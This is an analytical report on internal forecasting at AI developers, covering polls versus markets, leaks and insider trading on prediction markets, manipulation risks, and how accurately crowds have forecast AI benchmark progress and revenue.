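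Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the simple average of exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than that of honest ones, because averages tend not to be extreme enough and exaggeration offsets this. But an organiser with honest forecasts can extremise the average directly and choose by how much.

### Choosing a method for 15, 200 or 10,000 people

A prediction poll with two Delphi rounds is the best choice for 15 specialists. Atanasov and colleagues suggest having at least five to ten forecasters per question, so most of the group should answer every question. The organiser can report the median and range, and weight forecasters by accuracy only after they have forecast about twenty questions that have since resolved. A market scoring rule would still produce a price with so few people, but they would have to learn to trade and would have less reason to explain their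 reasoning.

With **200 staff**, a team poll is a good default, especially if the developer wants to find out who forecasts well. Among ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, rankings from one season to the next correlated at 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. A market scoring rule makes more sense if staff enjoy trading and the developer wants a price that moves as soon as someone learns something. An order book is a poor fit because 200 people answering 50 questions is only four people per question, and Atanasov and colleagues advise against order books when there are about five or fewer people per question.

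A developer with 10,000 staff can open a market to everyone, then invite the most successful traders to a private poll. An order book could work for popular questions, but a market scoring rule is safer because it also handles obscure ones. In the Good Judgment Project, top traders who moved to polls did about as well as people who had qualified through polls. If 1,000 employees take part, the top 2% is 20 people. Groups of 24 to 28 superforecasters did well on 136 questions over about nine months, but they were unusually active. The developer should therefore give its 20 people time to forecast during working hours.

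## Protecting secrets and preventing abuse

When a market is open to 10,000 employees, all of them can see its price. The price is useful because it combines what the best-informed staff know, so anyone who sees it can work out part of what those staff know.

Suppose a developer runs an internal market on whether Model X will finish training by June 30, and the price falls overnight from 70% to 25%. The odds of finishing on time have fallen sevenfold, from 7:3 to 1:3. A viewer can conclude that someone has strong evidence of a delay without seeing any confidential documents. A competitor could draw the same conclusion from a screenshot.

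### What an internal market can leak

Release dates are the easiest secret for employees to profit from. The employment law firm Littler lists the launch date of a tech company's app and the date of a chief executive's resignation among the things people have bet real money on. An internal market can reveal a release date to employees who have nothing to do with the launch. One who sees a 95% price on an October 14 launch could bet on Polymarket that evening.

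Training results matter more to competitors. The market price of a bet on how much a new training method will raise a test score shows whether the company's researchers think the method works. A competitor could use that information to decide whether to try something similar.

A question about a security weakness can do damage before anyone trades, because it can reveal where the developer suspects it is vulnerable. Anyone who reads "Will our testers reach the model's weights through the payroll software by March?" learns that the security team is worried about the payroll software, and a high price would confirm the worry. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model.

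### Limiting who sees what

The simplest control is to **restrict the group** that has access. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a price each year. The chance of a leak that year is about 1% with ten people and 9.5% with 100, and a leak is almost certain with 10,000. Because colleagues tend to make similar errors, a small group loses little accuracy on a sensitive question, provided that it includes the people who know the most.

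A company can limit what most staff learn from a prediction market by showing them only last month's prices, but traders need the current ones. A prediction poll is easier to keep secret because each person can submit a probability without seeing anyone else's, and only the decision-maker needs to see the result. For the most sensitive questions, this secrecy is a stronger reason to choose a poll than the small difference in accuracy between polls and markets. The Delphi method loses some of this advantage because the facilitator circulates participants' written reasons, which can reveal more than a number.

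An organiser can also use **coded questions**, such as "Will Heron pass test 14 by June 30?" Only people who know what Heron and test 14 are can forecast usefully, so the code is mostly another way to restrict the group. It hides the subject from someone who glimpses a forecaster's screen, but a colleague could work it out by noticing that the Heron question closed on the day Model X came out.

Some questions are too dangerous to ask even a small group. A market on which of five safeguards will fail first would give an attacker a ranked list of targets. The organiser can usually find a safer question that supports the same decision. For example, a forecast of whether testers will find at least one severe flaw in March helps a manager decide how many engineers to keep free for repairs, without showing where the flaw might be. Some teams may still decline, as the self-driving car company Waymo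 did when it refused to share its safety forecasts.

### How secrets reached outside markets

In one early case, which involved only play money, a Manifold user asked on May 20, 2023, whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. The user knew that one was coming. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of the leading AI developers would sign it.

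Traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed the price down from 50% to 10%, but people who had seen or heard about the statement kept buying. The center asked the user to delete the market because it needed time to prepare for the press. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. The user hid some comments and removed his real name from his account, which made other traders more suspicious. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, to hide how much they were accumulating, and others flooded the comments with jokes.

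The price was only 59% shortly before the statement came out on May 30. But several outsiders had already worked out that a statement was coming, partly because they recognised some buyers as people who worked in AI. One of the site's top forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but lost play money because he doubted the statement would come out in May. A market that shows who is trading can therefore cause a serious leak even when its price is modest.

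In December 2025, the holders of a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and The Information calculated from the accounts' public trades that four of them made more than $13,000 in total. The trades alone cannot show whether the account holders had inside information or guessed well.

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over bets on outside prediction markets. An internal investigation found that the employee had used confidential company information in those markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The article also describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. Thirteen accounts with no earlier activity, all opened within 40 hours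 of the launch of OpenAI's browser, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. This pattern is suspicious, but nobody has publicly tied most of these accounts to employees.

The most detailed allegations concern Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, betting on Google's list of the year's most-searched people, and made about $1.2 million. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how he allegedly bet first on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd ahead.

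Google said that the engineer had used a tool available to all employees, much as a company-wide market would be. Investigators could compare his use of the data with his trades. Entrepreneur's *Google engineer used confidential search data to win $1.2 million* reports that prosecutors allege he placed his most lucrative bet, of $381, three hours after opening the data. A developer that records who views its internal market prices, and when, would have similar evidence. TechSpot's *Google engineer charged after allegedly using confidential data* reports that by early December, people on social media were speculating that the account belonged to an insider.

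The case is unresolved. In the latest reported step, the engineer's lawyers filed a motion to dismiss on September 2. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting Wired, reports their argument that the bets were not "swaps", the kind of financial contract that prosecutors say US commodities law covers. They also argue that US law does not reach a foreigner who bet from Zurich on a platform outside the US, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. The motion does not outright deny that he made money from internal data. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates swaps in the United States, has brought a separate civil case (Michigan Public, 2026).

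Another prosecution may test the swap argument first. A US soldier has pleaded not guilty to using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that whether such bets are swaps will be left for his trial.

### New rules at employers and exchanges

The news site Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and funds and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception and had recently updated its policy, according to the same article. In July, Goldman Sachs barred its staff from certain prediction markets (Cohen, *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms*, 2026).

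Apple followed with its own restrictions, in a filing covered by AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). Its staff and contractors may still use prediction markets, but not with confidential information from their work. According to Mullan's *Apple Bans Staff Using Secrets On Prediction Markets* (2026), the ban extends to secrets about suppliers and customers, tips passed to other people, and relatives who live with an employee. It applies whether or not the law counts the bet as insider trading, so it does not depend on how the courts rule on swaps. An AI developer could use the same wording, since its staff also learn about chip makers and customers, and could add that internal forecasts are themselves confidential.

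The exchanges have also tightened their rules. Polymarket now forbids trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by anyone with enough authority to affect the outcome (*Polymarket Bans Insider Trading*). Kalshi has started to require employment information for some bets (Washenko, 2026, *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*). By its own count, Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. Kalshi's staff search social media and employment records for links between bettors and events (ABC News, 2026, *'Survival is at stake'*). These checks will miss an employee who passes a tip to a friend.

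### Should insiders trade?

The argument for insider trading is that it makes prices more accurate. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". A small business that builds its products on OpenAI's models would benefit from knowing when the next one will be released. If insiders were behind the GPT-5.2 bets, they moved the price in the right direction.

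The public may gain very little, though. If the 13 new accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser belonged to insiders, their trades gave everyone else at most 40 hours' notice, and OpenAI lost control over its own announcement. *Betting on Company Information*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, cites a February 2026 CFTC advisory that treats such trading as a wrong against the source of the information when the trader breaches a duty of trust by using it.

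Other traders lose as well. Suppose an outsider thinks a launch has a 30% chance, and one buyer in five already knows that it will happen. When someone wants to buy, the chance of a launch is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The outsider has to charge 44 cents to break even on a contract she would otherwise have sold for 30. A buyer without inside information who puts the chance at 35% will no longer trade with her. As ordinary traders leave, prices stop reflecting what they know, which may matter a lot on questions where no insider has the answer.

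Most of these objections don't apply inside a company, because the employer owns the information and wants staff to reveal it. With a market scoring rule, the organiser also pays part of the winnings from its own tokens. However, staff still have an incentive to trade on news before reporting it. For example, an engineer who discovers that a training run has failed could buy "no" contracts before telling her manager. The organiser can require staff to report such news before they trade on it, and can make the people who run a test ineligible for prizes on questions about it.

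### Traders who can change the outcome

Some traders can make their own forecasts come true. An engineer who has bet against an on-time launch could delay it by taking an extra week over a review. He might win $500, while the delay could cost the company millions. Safety test results are even easier to influence, because a tester can make a model look less dangerous by putting less effort into drawing out its abilities. The CFTC has warned exchanges about a similar weakness in bets on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

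A developer can use an unpaid poll to collect probabilities from people who can affect the result, and reserve prizes for everyone else. Banning people with influence entirely would remove many of the best-informed participants. The developer should also keep the stakes low, because few people would risk their jobs to win modest play-money prizes.

A manager might want to move the market price without affecting the outcome. Suppose the true chance of an on-time launch is 30%, and a manager who fears losing her budget pushes the price from 0.30 to 0.60. In a logarithmic market with b = 100, she pays 100 × ln(0.7/0.4) = 56 tokens for 125 contracts worth about 38 tokens on average. She expects to lose 18 tokens, and a trader who pushes the price back to 0.30 expects to gain 18. In theory, other traders therefore have an incentive to correct the price. But losing 18 play tokens matters little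 to a manager protecting her budget, and her staff may not want to bet against her.

Experimental evidence on how well prices recover from manipulation is mixed. In the laboratory market in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), some traders earned more if the price was high. Prices stayed as accurate as before because the other traders adjusted the offers they would accept. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race, with almost no net effect on how others bet. Rhode and Strumpf made planned trades in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US election, and prices soon returned close to their earlier levels.

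Later studies are less reassuring. In a 2013 laboratory study, Deck, Lin and Porter found that determined, well-funded manipulators could destroy the information in prices. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 Manifold markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

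An internal market on an unreleased model usually has few traders and no outside price, so a distorted price is likely to last. Limiting each person's stake per question makes the price harder to distort. Hiding traders' names from colleagues, but not from the organiser, makes it safer to bet against a manager. The organiser can also run a small private poll on the most important questions and investigate if its results differ widely from the market price.

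### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also go wrong because people act on it, and in some cases no forecast would be correct. Suppose a security breach has a 40% chance of happening if the company does nothing and a 5% chance if it adds guards, and the company will add guards whenever the market price is above 20%. If traders set the price at 40%, the company adds guards and the true chance falls to 5%. If traders foresee this and set the price at 5%, the company does nothing and the true chance is 40%.

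A gradual response can solve this. Suppose the risk is 40% without precautions, and the company takes enough precautions to cut it by one percentage point for every point on the price. A price of 20% then matches the remaining risk, because 40 − 20 = 20. But many safeguards are all-or-nothing. For those, the organiser can ask about something the response will not change, such as whether Model X will pass a hacking test before any safeguards are added. The company can then prepare for a dangerous model without making the forecast wrong.

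If traders put the chance of a breach at 40%, the company acts and no breach follows, their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, while a forecast of 2% gets almost the perfect score of 0. Ranking people on such questions therefore rewards those who dismissed the risk. It is fairer to cancel the question when the company acts and record what it did, but then the only forecasts left to score are for cases that nobody thought worth acting on.

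## How accurate crowd forecasts of AI progress have been

Forecasts of public benchmark scores mostly avoid that problem, because predicting the score on a mathematics test does not change how well models do on it. These forecasts also resolve within a year or two, and organisers have collected them since 2021. Crowds have usually underestimated what models could do by the resolution date, and some of their most accurate forecasts were partly luck.

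### How to judge a forecasting record

Suppose the best model scored 20% on a test two years ago and 40% last year. A crowd predicts 55% for this year, and the result is 62%. The crowd missed by seven points, which is better than assuming no change (a miss of 22 points) but worse than extending the earlier scores in a straight line to 60% (a miss of two).

A skill score puts such a comparison into one number:

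1 − (the crowd's error ÷ the simple method's error).

A perfect forecast scores 1, a crowd that only matches the simple method scores 0, and a crowd that does worse scores below 0. Here the crowd scores 1 − 7/22 = 0.68 against "no change" and 1 − 7/2 = −2.5 against trend extrapolation. Benchmark scores rise almost every year, so "no change" is easy to beat. The comparison with trend extrapolation is therefore more useful to a developer deciding whether a crowd is worth paying for.

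A forecasting record may also contain fewer separate tests than questions, because a model that improves at mathematics usually improves at programming too. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Five benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, according to the first section's formula for correlated errors, so a crowd whose forecasts are too low on all five may have made only one mistake.

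### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group paid forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, which came to about $20 per person for each year's question, with 60 to 70 participants. The first year's results were as follows.

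| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 43 points, only slightly more than the crowd's error of 38 points. The forecasters expected a score of 52% in 2025, and models nearly reached it three years early. The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more of the four results would fall outside their ranges only about 5% of the time. Progress was slower than expected only on CIFAR-10, the only one of the four benchmarks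 that measured robustness to attack.

The MATH result also shows that a forecast's accuracy can depend on the exact deadline. Google released its Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on June 30, the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

In the second year, the accuracy of different crowds varied greatly. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the best scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing techniques would already give 74.2%. Metaculus forecasters were well calibrated on both questions and slightly outperformed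 Steinhardt.

Low pay and the software may both explain part of the gap. One participant recalled in a comment that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. The same participant skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

Steinhardt had written down the reasoning behind his MATH forecast, so he could check it as well as the final number. He had listed possible sources of improvement and guessed how much each would add, such as about 5 points from extra training on mathematics. He got most of the sources right, but he forgot that larger models usually train on more data and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

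### The AI Digest survey of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a broader survey that AI Digest ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. The 421 respondents could answer as many questions as they liked. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents therefore expected much faster progress than the general public did, and probably faster than most AI researchers did.

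The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores are the ones respondents saw when the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
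| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The crowd easily beat a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, and its skill score relative to that forecast ranged from 0.57 on Cybench to 0.98 on FrontierMath.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Partway through the survey, after about a third of the respondents had answered, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median from after it was about 10 points too high. A survey that opened a month earlier or later would have missed by a wide margin.

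The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Many respondents who explained their answers had not looked at the trend and just thought the tasks were hard. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents knew that developers competed for high scores and expected them to get close to the maximum. Their forecasts were slightly too high, perhaps because models still failed at some tasks. Epoch AI calculates that the models it has tested have together solved 87% of the tasks, but no single model solved that many.

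Forecasters' general views about AI did little to predict their accuracy. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). A developer choosing forecasters can therefore learn little from asking when they expect human-level AI.

About a third of the answers included an 80% range. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench and only 58% on revenue. The average across the survey's seven numerical questions was 77%, close to the ideal 80%. But seven questions from one year are too few to establish that a crowd is well calibrated.

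### Risk levels and revenue

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas, under the safety rules it adopted in 2023.

| Area | Change in rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
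| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. This is a poor result on the questions closest to a decision about safeguards, although three questions are too few to show much about skill. The main error was on weapons, where respondents doubted that a model could give beginners much help. Specialists in the biology study described earlier made the same mistake.

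Revenue was a bigger surprise. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

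A fitted curve would probably have underestimated revenue as well. Several respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew by about 4.8 times. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

### Trouble with settling the answers

Several of these results depend on how the organisers handled problems that appeared after people had answered.

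In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its safety rules and stopped rating persuasion, so nobody could settle the forecasting question about it. OpenAI also changed how it rated biological and chemical risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question as ambiguous. The final analysis instead counts it as "yes" because GPT-5.2 appears to meet the old definition. A reasonable judge could have cancelled the question, which would have removed the crowd's worst risk forecast.

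**Two starting figures were out of date.** The survey materials gave 35% as the record on Cybench, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent predicted a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. For revenue, the materials gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's sales from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct base. The old figure could explain about 40% of the miss, and faster growth than expected explains the rest.

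The RE-Bench question was about all seven tasks, but the score of 1.13 covers only five and comes from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the crowd's near-perfect forecast could have been too low.

OSWorld's maintainers kept editing the tasks during the year, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. Epoch AI also raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the crowd's error. For FrontierMath, respondents saw a 24% score for o3 from OpenAI's own test, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was about 18.7%.

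A company running such a survey internally can avoid some of these problems by checking every starting figure on the day the survey opens and saving an unchanging copy of each test. It also helps if the judge doesn't compete. Eli Lifland, who made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, explains in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he submitted forecasts but kept his name off the leaderboard.

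### Apollo's fitted curve

In February 2025, a month after the AI Digest survey closed, Apollo Research published forecasts for some of the same benchmarks without using a crowd. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wanted to predict how well the best AI agent would perform at any given time. An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps.

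Apollo's researchers compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Two fitted the scores directly to a model's release date or to the computing power used to train it. The other four worked in two steps, first predicting a measure of general ability and then using that to predict the benchmark score. The researchers tested the methods on past results from 38 models and six benchmarks, and chose one of the two-step methods.

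1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of leading models on Chatbot Arena, the public-vote leaderboard now called Arena, by release date. Extend the line to get a rating for a future model.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a model's rating into a benchmark score.

The S-shape keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%. Suppose ratings rise by 100 points a year, and each 100 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by four. A model that solves 20% of tasks has odds of 1 to 4. The odds become 1 to 1 after one year, 4 to 1 after two and 16 to 1 after three, so the score goes from 20% to 50%, then 80%, then 94%. A straight line through the first three scores would predict 110% for the fourth.

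Apollo made separate forecasts for simple agents and for agents whose developers had worked hard on the tools and instructions. This table uses the forecasts for the second group where Apollo made them.

| Benchmark | Apollo's forecast for January 2026 | AI Digest median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (simple agents only) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

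On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, hundreds of people and a two-step formula produced almost the same forecasts, with the formula slightly closer on both. Averaging the two forecasts would not have helped, because both were too high on one benchmark and too low on the other.

The crowd did much better than Apollo on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unfair to Apollo. Apollo had no public results from well-developed agents, so it forecast only the performance of simple ones. It also warned that its method ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Its 95% range for when a model would reach a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that range, but a range of nearly eight years is too wide to help much in planning safeguards.

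### The record in 2026

Most of the forecasts settled so far were too low, though results for 2026 are still arriving. Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panelist. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

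| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | 14% (median specialist) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task a model completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (group medians) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
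| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last. He often picked a number halfway between the older trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. Second, he had thought of benchmark gains in percentage points instead of ratios. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem. Doubling the odds twice more gives about 8% and then 15%, whereas adding two points each time gives 6% and then 8%.

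The forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Even people with excellent records have been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year. She gave half of them about an 80% chance and half about 20%. She scored her forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

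By then, AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a task Cotra had put in the 80% group. They had also proved new theorems good enough for a leading journal, a task in the 20% group, though it was unclear whether they could write the papers unaided. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

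The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on January 25, and its questions resolve at the end of December. Two of them have matching markets on Manifold, and the organisers seem to have learned from 2025 when writing the rules. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses an index that combines many benchmarks, which makes the index less likely to reach a ceiling. If Epoch AI changes how it calculates the index, the judge may adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

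### Whether crowds now err low

The 2026 results make crowds look worse than they are, because forecasts that are too low can be proven wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. Suppose a crowd predicts a record score of 60% by December. If a model scores 70% in July, the forecast is already known to be too low, whereas nobody can be sure a forecast is too high until the end of December. A review in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too low, even if both kinds of error are equally common. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it could not yet count as a miss.

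Some forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, contained dozens of specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in. Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

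With those exceptions, crowds have underestimated what models can do in most of the years with good data. Results from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also suggest underestimation. The AI Digest crowd came closest, with three of its five benchmark forecasts within about 7 points, or the equivalent, of the actual result, but it consisted largely of people who already expected rapid progress. The evidence amounts to perhaps five or six separate tests once related questions are grouped, which is enough to suspect a bias but not to measure its size.

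It is safer for a developer to ask for a range and plan around its upper part than to add a fixed amount to every forecast, which would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse. In the earlier safeguards example, the developer should build early if the chance of crossing the threshold is above 20%. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60% on a hacking test, and the crowd's median forecast is 52%, with a 20% chance of a score above 63%. The chance of passing 60% is then more than 20%, so the developer should build the safeguards even though it expects the model to fall short. If the crowd's forecasts are usually too low, the case for building is even stronger.

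### What a crowd adds to a curve

On benchmarks with a few years of data, there is little evidence that crowds forecast better than a good trend line. The median forecast in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not beat one, and the AI Digest median was slightly less accurate than Apollo's curve on the two benchmarks that allow a fair comparison.

LEAP's forecast of task lengths suggests that a crowd can even make a forecast worse. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest task that models could complete 80% of the time was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists this figure as the starting point. The superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours by December, which implies that the length doubles about every seven months.

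People who fitted curves to the same kind of data expected faster growth. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters had just cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. If the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time doubles at these rates, even the old estimate gives 4.3 hours by December, and the new ones give 5.5 to 6.4 hours. Todd predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

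The same revision shows that fitting a curve also takes judgement, because the forecaster has to decide which models to include and whether a recent speed-up will last. Errors in the doubling time compound quickly. Over two years, a doubling time of 5.5 months implies growth of about 21 times, while 4 months implies 64 times. A crowd can help with these decisions. In a snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders put 70% on a doubling time below 4.5 months, a forecast that a developer can use directly in its own calculation.

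A crowd is also more useful when there is no trend line to extend. Nobody had a trend line for whether OpenAI would raise a risk rating, and none could have shown that OpenAI would change its rules in April. The AI Digest crowd did poorly on the ratings, but it gave probabilities that the organisers could score. A developer can find out where its own crowd helps by recording the trend line's forecast next to the crowd's for each question. If the trend line gives 60%, the staff say 50% and the result is 70%, the staff's forecast was less accurate than the trend line's. After about twenty reasonably separate questions, the developer will know whether to trust its staff when they depart from the trend line, and on which subjects.

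Developers can fit better curves than outsiders, because they can train small versions of a model first. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, as it reported on the model's release in March 2023. It trained models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted the formula

L = a × Cᵇ + c,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power, b is negative and c is the error that remains however much computing power the developer adds. This predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. It recorded the predictions before training ended. They were close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

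Other abilities were harder to predict. On one test, models had to judge whether a past bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so a curve fitted to their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

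## What internal markets achieved in other companies

Companies outside AI have run internal prediction markets since the 1990s, and economists have compared several of them with the companies' own forecasts. The markets were usually modestly more accurate, but most of the companies closed them.

### Hewlett-Packard's sales forecasts

Hewlett-Packard's managers used official sales forecasts to set quotas and pay as well as to predict demand, so people had reasons other than accuracy to argue for a high or low number. In 1996, the company and the California Institute of Technology began testing a market that paid people only for being right. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes how it worked.

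For most questions, the organisers divided a product's possible monthly sales into about ten ranges and created a contract for each. The contract for the correct range paid $1. Traders received contracts and cash at the start, so they could not lose their own money. Most traders came from marketing and finance, and the organisers chose people who were likely to know different things. They added about five laboratory researchers who knew little about the products but kept trading active. Each market ran for a week and opened at lunch and overnight, because management did not want it to distract people from work. Between 7 and 26 people traded on each question.

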